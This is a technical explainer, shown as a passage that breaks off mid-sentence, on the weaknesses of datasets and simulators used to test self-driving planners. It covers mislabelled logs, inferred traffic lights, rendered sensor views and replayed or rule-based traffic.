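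A detector trained on data with unlabelled parked cars learns to report moving cars and ignore stationary ones, which is dangerous when a car ahead has stopped in the lane. Holtz and colleagues do not say what share of the labels is wrong. The dataset's makers had not published the routes or the program that drove them, so Holtz and colleagues could not repair or extend the dataset and recorded their own. The flaws they describe are in the training data, so they lower a planner's score on the test routes only if the planner learned from the faulty labels.

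### Traffic lights the car could not see

Some information is missing because the machine making the recording could not sense it. A car's cameras see the traffic lights that face its own lane but usually not those facing the cross street. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports the extent of this problem in a large public collection of clips from Waymo's cars. More than 360,000 of the 530,000 nine-second scenarios include traffic lights, and 71.7% of the signal states in those scenarios were missing or marked as unknown. Some of the recorded states were also wrong. For example, the data showed a red light while several cars crossed the stop line at speed.

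A simulator can replay a log even if the traffic light states are missing from the recording. But when reactive agents replace the recorded traffic, the simulator needs light states to determine when each agent may go.

Yan and colleagues infer the colours of traffic lights from how cars move. A car that approaches the stop line fast without slowing probably has a green light, and a car that brakes to a halt there probably has a red one. Their program weighs this evidence against whatever the dataset recorded. It then picks the closest match among the combinations of lights that US signal controllers allow, so that conflicting streams of traffic never have green together. A typical four-way junction has ten such combinations. The program also removes colour changes too brief to be real.

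They tested the method on a simulation of one junction in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where the true signal states were known. They hid most of the signals, and the method correctly recovered 96% to 98% of the states, but they had tuned the program on the same junction. The true states are unknown in the real data, so they counted the vehicles that seemed to run a red light. These made up 15.7% of vehicles in the original data and 2.9% after the repair.

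Part of that fall is automatic, because the method chooses the lights to agree with the traffic. It also assumes that drivers nearly always obey them. When a driver runs a red light, the method can mark the light as green and erase the violation. The repaired data are probably better for simulating ordinary traffic, but they are poor evidence of how often people run red lights.

### Filming robotaxis from a helicopter

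Checking a dataset for consistency can reveal implausible entries, but plausible ones may still be wrong. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests the dataset against outside measurements of driverless taxis in and around Phoenix, Arizona. In January 2023, a helicopter followed the taxis at 500 feet and filmed them with a high-resolution camera, in clear weather between 11 am and 5 pm. Software then extracted the path of every vehicle in view.

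They also measured the error of their own method. They marked 40 reference points along a 2.2-kilometre stretch of road and went through the video by hand to find when vehicles passed them. They then compared 60 distances obtained this way with the software's distances. The error along the road averaged 0.28 metres, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.08 metres. A gap involves two vehicles, so its error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about 1.5 metres. Speeds were much more accurate, with an error standard deviation of 0.06 m/s.

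Zhang and colleagues compared three situations.

| Situation | Phoenix sample | Waymo dataset sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi pulls away from a light behind a human driver | 7 | 169 | Time gap about 2 seconds in Phoenix, shorter than any in the Waymo dataset |
| Car brakes to a stop behind another | 38 | 775 | Phoenix recordings differ more from the Waymo ones than those differ from each other (p < 0.0001) |
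| Robotaxi changes lanes between two cars | 13 | 200 | Same kind of difference (p = 0.0086) |

The traffic-light comparison used timings of the Phoenix cars taken by hand from the video, to within about 0.1 seconds. The other two comparisons used dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two recordings in time until they line up as well as possible. A driver who brakes in the same way half a second later therefore counts as similar. The remaining differences in gaps, speeds and relative speeds give a distance between the two recordings.

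Measurement error in the Phoenix data would inflate that distance, so Zhang and colleagues estimated what it would be without the error. They added artificial noise with $\lambda$ times the variance of the known error, for $\lambda = 0$, 1 and 2, and computed the average distance $T(\lambda)$ each time. The total error variance is proportional to $1+\lambda$, so an error-free measurement corresponds to $\lambda=-1$. A quadratic curve through the three results gives

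$$T(-1) = 3\,T(0) - 3\,T(1) + T(2)$$

Even after this correction, the Phoenix recordings differed from the Waymo dataset. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains too few short time gaps and too little hard braking, and that models built on it alone may underestimate the risk in real traffic.

The evidence for the time gaps is more direct than the evidence for braking, although the clearest time-gap result rests on seven observations. The published braking result is an overall distance between recordings, which does not separate harder braking from shorter gaps or different speeds. The p-values also appear too small, because the test shuffled the distances between pairs of recordings as if they were independent. Each of the 38 Phoenix braking episodes appears in 775 pairs, and each of the 13 lane changes appears in 200.

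The comparison also does not show what caused the differences. Zhang and colleagues stress that the Waymo clips come from several cities and predate 2021, while their own come from one area in 2023. Waymo had changed its software between those dates. A newer driving policy that pulls away faster would produce the shorter gaps even if both sets of recordings were perfect.

Comparing only human drivers reduces the influence of Waymo's software. When one human driver followed another away from a light, the time gaps in Phoenix and in the Waymo dataset did not differ detectably. Zhang and colleagues then compared the Waymo dataset with a 2005 study of three US junctions. The second car in the queue followed the first after an average of 2.89 seconds in the Waymo dataset and 2.31 seconds in the older study. Later cars also took longer in the Waymo dataset.

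Smoothing is an unlikely cause of that difference. Averaging positions over one second would shift the recorded position of a car accelerating at 2 m/s² by only 8 centimetres, which changes the moment it crosses the line by a few hundredths of a second. Differences between the junctions, the drivers or the years seem more likely causes. Smoothing is still a plausible cause of the missing hard braking, because it flattens brief changes in acceleration.

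Outside measurements are the best check on a log, but they must be more accurate than the log itself. Helicopter measurements of gaps, accurate to within 1.5 metres, cannot confirm or refute timing errors of half a metre. Zhang and colleagues recommend releasing raw sensor data together with outside measurements of the same drives, which would let researchers distinguish errors in the log from changes in traffic or software.

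### What never reaches the dataset

Even a perfectly accurate log lacks whatever nobody recorded or kept, and crashes are the clearest example. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each, or 574 hours in total. At 25 miles per hour, the recording car would cover about 14,000 miles in that time. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, it would be expected to have about 0.03 crashes. Even if every clip also followed 30 other cars from start to finish, the expected total would be below one. This estimate is rough because Waymo chose clips that show road users interacting, but a dataset of this size can't provide much evidence about how crashes unfold.

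Near-crashes are more common than crashes, but researchers can lose them when they clean the data. Zhang and colleagues discarded any episode with an acceleration above 10 m/s² or a gap that changed by more than 30 metres in a tenth of a second, because they assumed the tracking had failed. This removed fewer than 1% of episodes and did not noticeably change their results. However, an emergency stop on a dry road comes close to the acceleration limit, and a little jitter in the tracking could push the recorded value over it.

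Short clips also cut off long interactions. If half of all drivers at a busy junction wait 5 seconds for a gap and the other half wait 30, the average wait is 17.5 seconds. A 20-second clip cannot contain a complete 30-second wait, so a researcher who uses only complete waits will get an average of 5 seconds. A simulated driver built on that figure would pull out far too readily. Researchers receive many of Waymo's clips as nine-second scenarios, which leave out even more of what led up to a merge.

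Test results also depend on where and when the data were recorded. Instrumented cars are expensive, so most public datasets come from a few cities. nuScenes covers two, nuPlan four and Argoverse six. Some data also go out of date. Waymo has added no new drives to its motion dataset since 2021, although it has added maps, lidar data and other information. A failure rate averaged over any of these datasets weights each situation by how often it appears in that dataset.

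In robotics, people often deliberately remove failures from recorded data. An operator who teaches a robot arm by steering it through a task may keep the 100 attempts that worked and delete the 20 in which the mug slipped. This makes sense if the robot is supposed to imitate the successes, but the deleted recordings were the best evidence of how a grip fails. Without them, an engineer who later wants to check whether a simulated mug slips realistically has nothing to compare it with.

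### Recovering scenes from dashcam video

Video from ordinary drivers can fill some of these gaps. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam recordings of roadworks in 17 US cities into 4,244 scenes that a driving simulator can run. Several of these cities appear in no earlier planning dataset. Roadworks are a good test because cones and temporary signs contradict the map, and because driverless cars still struggle with them. Waymo recalled about 3,900 robotaxis in 2026 after some drove into motorway work zones.

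A single forward-facing camera records no distances, and driving straight ahead changes the view too little for software to work them out reliably. Ghosh and colleagues therefore match the video with street-level photographs whose positions are known, and use both to reconstruct the camera's path and the scene around it. Other software finds the vehicles, cones and signs, places them in three dimensions and smooths their paths. The lanes come from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain.

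On nuScenes drives, for which the true path is known, the reconstruction failed in 57% of scenes without the street photographs, and the median scale of the rest was off by 57%. With the photographs, it succeeded in every scene and the scale was off by 0.2%. But the whole scene could still be 3 to 9 metres from its true place on the map. That shift doesn't change the gaps between vehicles, because everything moves together, but it can put the ego vehicle in the wrong lane, since a US lane is roughly 3.5 metres wide.

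Ghosh and colleagues replayed each driver's recorded path in the nuPlan simulator to find scenes consistent enough for closed-loop tests. All the drivers had got through without incident, so a good reconstruction should score well. The researchers kept the 2,201 scenes that scored above 90 out of 100.

This filter catches phantom objects in the road and paths that miss the map, but it can also reject accurate scenes. The simulator deducts points for hard braking, sharp steering and a short time to collision, all of which can occur when a careful driver avoids someone else's mistake. Human drives in a difficult subset of nuPlan, recorded with full sensor equipment, score only 85 when replayed this way. Many of the rejected scenes were evidently usable. A driving model trained only on scenes outside the closed-loop set predicted the human's path in new work zones with an average error of 0.85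 metres, compared with 0.83 for a model trained on accepted scenes and 1.39 for one trained without either set.

Existing planners did poorly on the accepted scenes. PDM-Closed scored 54, down from 92 among reactive traffic on ordinary nuPlan scenes. Part of the drop comes from a stricter rule that counts only the lanes the human used as drivable, so a planner loses points for taking another safe route. When Ghosh and colleagues allowed all mapped lanes in a replay with recorded traffic, PDM-Closed's score rose only from 53 to 57. Removing all moving road users had little effect on the planners' scores, so the layout of the work zone seems to be the main difficulty.

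The recovered scenes contain no traffic-light states and nothing outside the dashcam's forward view, and all of them come from daytime drives in good weather. The software smooths other vehicles' paths by assuming they move at constant velocity, which is a poor assumption during hard braking. Because the filter tends to remove near-misses and evasive manoeuvres, the closed-loop scenes cover unusual places better than unusual behaviour.

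## Simulating what the sensors would see

The planners that Ghosh and colleagues tested in roadworks received the positions of lanes, cones and cars directly. Many newer policies work from camera images and laser returns instead. If such a policy steers a metre to the left of the recorded path, the test has to supply a view that no camera recorded.

Sliding the recorded image sideways does not produce that view. When a camera moves sideways by a distance $d$, an object at distance $Z$ moves across the image by about

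$$\Delta x = f\,\frac{d}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. For an image 1,600 pixels wide that covers 70 degrees, $f$ is about 1,140. Moving the camera one metre shifts a cyclist 10 metres away by 114 pixels and a lorry 100 metres away by only 11. Near objects slide across far ones, and things come into view that the log never captured, such as a child behind a parked van. Laser pulses sent from the new position also hit different surfaces. Developers can calculate the missing sensor data from a hand-built model of the scene or from a reconstruction of the log, or they can have a learned model generate it.

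### Game engines

A game engine such as the one behind CARLA draws a scene from 3D models of roads, buildings, cars and people. At each step it uses the position of every object, the weather, the light and each sensor's position on the car to calculate which surface each pixel or laser beam meets and how bright that surface would look. The camera can go anywhere without loss of image quality, and an engineer can rerun the same merge at dusk or in rain.

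The images still differ from photographs, which caused trouble for the camera-based planners in BridgeSim. Real laser pulses sometimes fail to return from dark or wet surfaces, and an engine that leaves this out gives the policy more information than a real sensor would. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *AETHER* that hand-built models are expensive to produce in quantity, which limits how many real places a developer can copy.

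### Reconstructing a logged scene

Software can instead build the 3D scene from the log, using the recorded images and laser returns, the sensor positions, and the tracked boxes around other vehicles. One approach stores the scene in a neural field, a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw one pixel, the software queries the network at many points along the line of sight and combines the results.

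Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a very large number of soft-edged ellipsoids, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. For each pixel, the software sorts the ellipsoids that overlap it from front to back. If ellipsoid $i$ has colour $c_i$ and opacity $\alpha_i$ at that pixel, the pixel's colour is

$$C=\sum_i w_i c_i,\qquad w_i=\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

If the front ellipsoid has an opacity of 0.6 and the one behind it has an opacity of 0.5, they contribute 60% and 20% of the colour, which leaves 20% for whatever lies further back. To fit the scene, the software draws it from the recorded positions, compares the result with the recorded images and adjusts the ellipsoids to reduce the difference. AETHER, a simulator built on this method, repeats these steps 30,000 times per scene. Each vehicle has its own set of ellipsoids, so an engineer can move it independently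 of the street.

AETHER also calculates laser returns from the same ellipsoids, so a car that moves in the image moves in the lidar data. For each pulse, it blends the ellipsoids along the beam into a small flat surface and computes the distance to it. On lidar sweeps withheld from the fitting, the median error was about 8 centimetres, but the root-mean-square error was 2.85 metres. This is presumably because a few pulses land on the wrong side of an edge, which makes their distances very inaccurate. The withheld sweeps came from the recorded path, so they do not measure accuracy away from it.

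Reconstructions typically fail once the ego leaves the recorded path, because the fitting process penalises only errors visible from the recorded positions. An ellipsoid at the wrong distance is not penalised if it lines up with the right background from all of those positions, but from two metres to the side it appears as a smudge above the road. Surfaces that no sensor recorded come out as blur or holes, so the far side of a parked car may be missing if the ego passed it on only one side.

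Some developers clean up the rendered images. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes a set of tools in which NuRec reconstructs scenes from Gaussians, AlpaSim runs the policy in them, and a model called Harmonizer corrects artefacts, mismatched lighting and flicker.

### World models that generate video

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next observations from past ones and the ego's actions. Because it has learned from a great deal of video what streets tend to look like, it can fill in places that no sensor recorded. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report by Basant, Kar and colleagues, describes one that works in closed loop with AlpaSim:

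1. The policy chooses an action, and AlpaSim moves the ego accordingly.
2. AlpaSim draws a sketch of the scene from the new camera position, with lanes as coloured lines and road users as shaded boxes.
3. OmniDreams combines the sketch with a text description of the weather and light and with its memory of earlier frames. It then generates the next eight frames, which go to the policy. (The first step also uses one ordinary image.)

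Eight frames cover about 0.27 seconds if they follow the training video's rate of 30 per second, and a new decision cannot change the view during that time. The single-camera version generates 68 frames a second on one high-end graphics processor, which is faster than real time. AETHER takes about two seconds, including the planner's computing time, for each quarter-second step.

OmniDreams learned from about 21,500 hours of driving recorded in 15 countries, with boxes that software estimated from the recordings. Any systematic error in those boxes can carry over into the generated images. If the training boxes sit half a metre too far forward, the model learns to draw each car half a metre behind its box. The simulator would then score the gap to the box, while the policy reacts to the gap in the image.

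Waymo (2026) describes the Waymo World Model, which is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control the ego vehicle's driving, the road layout, the traffic lights and other road users, and can change the weather or time of day with a written prompt. The published examples include a tornado and an elephant. Waymo says the model can be used to check whether the car could safely have driven more confidently where it yielded, which the merge log does not show. It also says that Gaussian reconstructions break down when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, whereas its world model stays realistic.

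The British driverless-car developer Wayve has built a similar series of models. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates the video that cameras all round the car would record. Its inputs are the car's speed and the curvature of its path, the country, weather and time of day, the road layout, and the position and size of each road user. According to EVMagz, its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on about ten times as much data. GAIA-3 can also redraw a scene as a differently equipped vehicle would record it.

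These models have no fixed 3D scene to draw from, so nothing guarantees that a street stays the same from one moment to the next. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a coherent video from a consistent world. Suppose a motorcycle passes behind a lorry and never comes out. Each frame follows smoothly from the one before, but the motorcycle is no longer in the simulation, so a planner can merge into the space where it should be without recording a collision.

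Training data can cause a less visible error. Logs contain few mistakes, so a model trained on them has few examples of what follows one. If the ego steers at a parked car, the model may generate a scene without a collision, because that is the usual outcome in its data. OmniDreams limits this risk by taking the positions of the ego and other road users from the simulator, but the image can still contradict those positions.

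Developers have published little evidence of how accurate these models are. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claim that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirror real-world driving results. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

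### Realistic images can still mislead a planner

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of real images and a set of simulated ones after both pass through an image-recognition network. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. But FID describes whole sets of images, and a distant pedestrian takes up a tiny part of one image, so a simulator could erase many such pedestrians without raising its FID much.

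A more relevant test is to run the policy's own object detector on the simulated images. If it finds the same cars and people as in the real images, the policy at least starts from similar information. NVIDIA ran a similar test with a separate detector on 1,000 withheld clips. One intermediate version of OmniDreams was 18% worse than another on a video counterpart of FID, but its vehicle-detection score was 42% lower (0.221 against 0.378). The final real-time version scored 0.400. NVIDIA's summary doesn't include the detector's score on the original clips, so it's unclear how much lower the scores on the generated clips were.

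The AETHER study, from November 2026, includes real images. Li and colleagues used 17 scenes from nuScenes and ran the detectors of two planners, UniAD and VAD, on images from seven simulators and reconstruction methods. The detection score is mean average precision, from 0 to 1. It rises when the detector finds more of the vehicles and pedestrians within 50 metres and falls when the detector reports things that aren't there. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true one, and the score is averaged over distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

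| Images from | FID on path | UniAD on path | UniAD 3 m off | UniAD on path, pedestrians only | VAD on path | VAD 3 m off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cameras | – | 0.380 | – | 0.345 | 0.202 | – |
| UniSim (reimplemented) | 136.4 | 0.107 | 0.091 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.034 |
| NeuroNCAP | 40.4 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.043 |
| HUGSIM | 37.4 | 0.241 | 0.197 | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.068 |
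| PVG | 56.8 | 0.232 | 0.161 | 0.126 | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Street Gaussians | 42.2 | 0.253 | 0.215 | 0.136 | 0.107 | 0.080 |
| OmniRe | 47.2 | 0.263 | 0.235 | 0.137 | 0.107 | 0.081 |
| AETHER | 16.9 | 0.265 | 0.242 | 0.137 | 0.170 | 0.149 |

NeuroNCAP's images look more realistic than OmniRe's by FID, but UniAD's detection score on them is less than half as high. (UniSim's row is harsher than the method deserves, because three of its 17 scenes came out almost blank.)

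AETHER differs from OmniRe only in passing each reconstructed image through a restorer, a network that removes artefacts. This made the images more realistic, cutting the FID from 47.2 to 16.9. It raised the score of one planner, VAD, from 0.107 to 0.170 but barely changed that of another, UniAD, so a developer has to repeat the detection test for each policy.

UniAD's score drops far more when AETHER's images replace the real ones than when the simulated camera then leaves the recorded path. It falls from 0.380 to 0.265 with simulated images at the recorded positions, and then to 0.242 when the camera moves three metres sideways. Nearly all of the initial loss comes from pedestrians, for whom the score drops from 0.345 to 0.137, while the score for vehicles drops only from 0.415 to 0.392. People are hard to reconstruct because they are small in the image and change shape as they walk. A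 simulated test of how UniAD behaves around pedestrians would therefore put UniAD at a serious disadvantage even if the ego vehicle never left its recorded path.

### A limit on how far the ego may stray

Li and colleagues use the detection score to decide how far from the recorded path a simulation remains usable. Let $AP(d)$ be the score when the ego is a distance $d$ to the side of the path. The share of detection that survives the move is

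$$\rho(d)=\frac{AP(d)}{AP(0)}$$

The trust limit $d^*$ is the largest distance up to which $\rho$ stays at or above 0.9. For VAD, $\rho$ is $0.163/0.170\approx0.96$ at two metres and $0.149/0.170\approx0.88$ at three. The experiment tested only whole metres, so VAD's limit is set at 2 metres, although a straight line between the two points would cross 0.9 at about 2.7 metres. UniAD kept at least 94% of its score in closed-loop runs that began up to three metres off the path. Its limit is therefore set at 3 metres, but this was the largest starting offset tested, so the true limit may be higher.

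The ratio uses the wrong baseline for a claim about real driving, because $AP(0)$ comes from rendered images. If the real-image score were the denominator, UniAD's ratio would be 0.70 before it left the path, and it would have no trusted region. The published ratio would also give an unlimited radius to a simulator whose images were equally bad everywhere. Li and colleagues state that the limit does not certify real-world fidelity, and they report the loss on the path separately.

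Averaging over classes hides a larger drop for pedestrians. Three metres off the path, UniAD keeps 94% of its rendered-image score for vehicles but only 83% for pedestrians ($0.114/0.137$), so a limit calculated for pedestrians alone would be shorter. VAD's 2-metre limit is less certain. Its detection score in closed-loop runs was only 0.03, too low to give a stable ratio, so the limit comes from images drawn at fixed offsets.

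During a test, AETHER marks each step as trusted or untrusted. In a trusted step, the ego must also point within 10 degrees of the recorded direction, a limit that Li and colleagues chose rather than derived from detection scores. Most untrusted steps broke only this limit. Across four planners, 78% of steps were trusted. When traffic reacted to the ego, 64% of the collisions that were the ego's fault happened in trusted steps. VAD's share was 51% with the 10-degree limit, 35% with a 5-degree limit and 53% with a 15-degree limit.

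A simulated driving test isn't necessarily valid just because the system still detects objects. Li and colleagues started UniAD at different distances from the recorded path and scored its driving from 0 to 1 with the NAVSIM formula.

| Starting distance from path | 0 m | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD's driving score | 0.515 | 0.432 | 0.289 | 0.253 |

The score halved over a range in which UniAD's detector kept nearly all of its accuracy. Other parts of its perception, such as its estimate of where the lanes are, may have got worse. The task may also be harder, because a car that starts three metres off course may be in the wrong lane or close to the kerb, and UniAD learned from drivers who were rarely in that position. A drop from that second cause would be a correct result. Nobody has tested UniAD in a real car from the same displaced positions, so we can't tell how much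 of the drop each cause explains.

Results with a second restorer, the publicly released network Difix, further weaken the link between detection and driving. With Difix, UniAD's detection fell to 69% of its on-path level within the first metre. This fault in the images did not show up in FID, which was nearly the same as for AETHER's images. It also made no visible difference to UniAD's driving. From a start two metres off the path, UniAD's driving score was 0.296 with Difix and 0.289 with AETHER's own restorer.

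### Redrawing one car

In September 2026, Zhao, Liao and colleagues tested the effect of rendering on driving more directly in *RECAST*. They reconstructed nine scenes from Waymo's public data with Street Gaussians and removed all moving traffic except one car, which cut in front of the ego, approached it head-on or stood still facing it. They tested each of these behaviours with two sets of distances and speeds in every scene, for a total of 54 runs of 16 seconds each. The planner GTRS-Dense drove the ego using images from three forward-facing cameras.

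In one set of runs, the other car kept the appearance that Street Gaussians had recovered from the log, with surfaces missing or distorted where the log had not shown them. In the other set, RECAST replaced it with a complete car, which a network generated from a single photograph in the log. RECAST used the logged box and laser returns to fit this car into the right place. Both sets had the same background, starting positions, rule controlling the other car's motion, and boxes used to detect collisions.

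GTRS-Dense avoided a collision in 12 of the 54 runs with the original car and in 34 with the complete one, a difference of 41 percentage points (95% interval 26 to 56). With complete cars generated by two other programs on the same background, it avoided a collision in 33 and 30 runs, so the result depends much more on whether the car is complete than on which program generates it.

There were no real runs to compare these numbers with, so none of them is known to be right. GTRS-Dense's 34 may be no closer to its true result than its 12, because a complete, cleanly drawn car on an otherwise empty road may be easier to detect than a real one in traffic.

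### Whose failure was it?

When a planner hits a car in a reconstructed scene, it may have misjudged the gap, as it would have on a real road. Or the near side of the car may have been missing from the image, so the planner kept going when it would otherwise have braked. That decision then moves the ego vehicle to a position from which the next image shows even less of the car. By the moment of impact, the effects of a small rendering flaw and a series of bad decisions are hard to separate, and the collision record looks the same as if the planner had misjudged the gap.

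Artefacts can also hide failures. A smudge over the road in the simulated image may make a planner brake unnecessarily and so avoid a crash that it would have had in reality. Engineers are less likely to notice this because they tend to investigate runs that end in a crash rather than runs without one.

To investigate a simulated crash, developers can rerun the scene with a different renderer and change nothing else, as in RECAST. If the crash disappears, the images probably contributed to it. If it persists, the planner is the likelier cause, though two renderers built from the same log can share the same gaps. Developers can also compare the plans a policy makes from real and rendered images of the same moment. With AETHER, these plans differed by an average of 0.41 metres for UniAD and 0.38 for VAD, compared with 0.46 and 0.70 with Street Gaussians. This comparison works only on the recorded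 path, where real images exist.

NVIDIA swapped renderers on a larger scale, running four policies through 501 scenes with images from NuRec and again with images from OmniDreams. It kept the traffic, physics and starting conditions the same. Both renderers produced the same ranking of the four policies, which is useful but fairly weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of four items match one time in 24, and three of the policies were the same model with one, two or four cameras. Most reasonable simulators would show some advantage for more cameras. NVIDIA treats NuRec as a stand-in for reality because it fits each recording closely, but the fit is close only near the recorded path. OmniDreams is most useful far from that path, where NuRec cannot be used to check it.

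### What image restoration repairs and what it may add

Restorers learn from pairs of images. To train AETHER's restorer, Li and colleagues stopped some reconstructions early, so that the rendered images had the blur and smudges typical of views away from the recorded path. They paired each rendered image with the real photograph from the same position and trained the network to turn the first into the second. The 2,400 pairs came from 20 scenes that they left out of all their tests. In a simulation, the restorer processes every image before the planner receives it.

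Some planners can hardly be tested without image restoration. VAD completed 10% of its route on raw images and 42% on restored ones. With restoration, UniAD detected 69% of the pedestrians that Li and colleagues had inserted into the scenes, up from 54% without it. Removing the restorer changed whether a collision occurred in 10% of runs with UniAD and 15% with TransFuser, another of the four planners. Some of those changes are due to chance, since at least 5% of outcomes also changed when the same test was repeated.

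The restorer adds plausible detail that was not recorded. In AETHER's 58 closed-loop scenes, restoration brought images at the logged positions closer to the real photographs on a measure designed to follow human perception, but slightly further from them pixel by pixel. This hardly matters for a wall or a hedge. But when a distant blur could be a pedestrian or a post, the network generates a sharp image of one possibility, and the planner receives that guess as sensor input. The complete cars in RECAST raise the same problem, because a network given only the front of a car must generate the back without any record of it.

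Li and colleagues checked whether restoration moves objects. Within the outlines of vehicles and people, the median shift was 0.05 pixels, so the images stayed aligned with the lidar data. A standard detector found 13,185 vehicles and people in the restored images, compared with 11,436 in the raw ones. Most of the extra detections are probably real objects that had been too blurred to recognise, since VAD's score against the true positions also rose. But neither the shift nor the count would show whether restoration had occasionally added a pedestrian who wasn't there.

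Restoration changes only the images, so an invented object would have no matching lidar returns. A policy that uses both sensors might discount the object, or might react to the conflict in a way it never would on a real road. Among AETHER's four planners, only GaussianFusion used lidar. The plans it made from simulated images were on average 0.76 metres from those it made from real images, with or without restoration.

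## Simulating other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians

Accurate images would let the policy locate the other car in the merge, but whether the merge succeeds also depends on what that car's driver does next. A simulator can determine the driver's actions by replaying the log, applying a fixed rule, or using a model that has learned from many logs how people tend to drive.

### Repeating the recorded motion

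Log replay reproduces other road users' behaviour exactly for as long as the ego vehicle does what the recorded vehicle did. Suppose the ego and a car 10 metres behind it both travel at 10 m/s. Neither car braked in the log, but the new policy brakes at 3 m/s². The replayed follower keeps its speed, so the gap shrinks by $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds, and the cars collide after 2.6 seconds. A human driver who braked equally hard 0.8 seconds after the ego would travel 8 metres further than it and stop 2 metres behind it.

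Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. In the recorded merge, the driver behind slowed down because the ego vehicle moved in front. If the new policy waits before merging, the replayed car still slows down at the recorded time and leaves a gap that a real driver might have closed.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of replay in AETHER. They ran four planners through 55 scenes from three starting states each, once with replayed vehicles and once with reactive ones. This produced 656 usable pairs of runs. A collision counted as the ego's fault unless the ego was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Collisions that were not the ego's fault occurred in 195 runs with replay and 9 with reactive traffic. Of the replay crashes, 98% were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed braking harder than 4 m/s². Typically, the ego drove more slowly than the human had.

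The ego caused a collision in 113 runs with replayed traffic and in 139 with reactive traffic. This rise of 4 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 10) could easily be chance, yet Li and colleagues state in their abstract that replay under-counts the collisions the ego causes. Their reactive traffic also adds cars where the recorded traffic thins out, which gives the ego more cars to hit, so even a significant rise would not have been due to the reactions alone.

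The four planners ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, although the differences between neighbouring planners were too small to be sure of their order. Replay may therefore be good enough for a rough comparison, even though its 195 rear-end collisions badly inflate the crash rate. Nobody has compared the reactive traffic with real driving, and its 9 rear-end collisions may be too few, because real drivers do sometimes run into the car ahead.

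### Following a fixed rule

AETHER's reactive cars follow their recorded path and speed until something blocks the way. They then brake according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the same rule that controls reactive cars in nuPlan. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $g$ to the vehicle ahead, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which that gap is closing:

$$a=a_{\max}\left(1-\frac{v^4}{v_0^4}-\frac{G^2}{g^2}\right)$$

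$$G=s_0+\max\left(0,\;vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}b}}\right)$$

On an empty road, a stationary car accelerates at its maximum, $a_{\max}$. The second term in the brackets grows with speed and cancels the acceleration once the car reaches its desired speed $v_0$. The third term makes the car brake when the gap is shorter than the desired gap $G$. $G$ is the sum of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance the car covers in $T$ seconds, and an allowance for closing speed. This allowance is smaller if the driver is willing to brake harder (a larger $b$). AETHER sets $a_{\max}$ to 2 m/s², $b$ to 3 m/s², $s_0$ to 2.5 metres and $T$ to 1.2 seconds.

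With these values, the rule's desired gap for a car following another at a steady 10 m/s is 14.5 metres. The follower in the braking example had a gap of only 10 metres. If its desired speed is 15 m/s, the rule makes it brake at 2.6 m/s² before the ego has done anything. Human drivers often keep shorter gaps than the rule would, so Li and colleagues switch it off between two recorded cars while both are within a metre of their logged positions.

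IDM considers only the vehicle ahead in its own lane. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that IDM cars ignore a neighbour trying to change lanes, then brake too hard once it has moved over. Suppose the ego merges at 10 m/s, 8 metres in front of an IDM car travelling at its desired speed of 15 m/s. The IDM car's desired gap jumps to 36 metres, and the formula gives a deceleration of 40 m/s², about five times that of hard braking. A driver who braked at a comfortable 3 m/s² would have matched the ego's speed with nearly 4 metres to spare.

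The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) does not control steering, so nuPlan's cars keep to the centre of their lanes and never swerve or change lanes. At a junction, an IDM car can drive straight into the ego vehicle's path because the model does not treat a car crossing from the side as being ahead. The model also leaves out inattention and reaction time. nuPlan replays the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists because, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the simulator, their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

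*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes replayed drivers as far too aggressive, because nothing makes them deviate from their recorded paths, and drivers simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as too accommodating. A planner can exploit IDM drivers by cutting in anywhere.

The choice of traffic can decide the result of a test. Li and colleagues replaced AETHER's traffic with three plain IDM cars, which changed whether a collision occurred in 52% of UniAD's runs and 45% of TransFuser's. Repeating the same test changed the collision outcome in 5% to 6% of runs. UniAD's driving score rose from 0.44 to 0.59 with the IDM cars. Some of the difference is due to having fewer cars on the road.

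### Learning from logs

SMART, a widely used traffic model, works much like a language model. It has a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements, each lasting half a second. Given the map and the last second of everyone's motion, the network gives each road user a probability for every movement in the vocabulary. The simulator picks one movement for each, moves everybody, and asks again. During training, the network learns to give high probability to the movements that people made in the logs:

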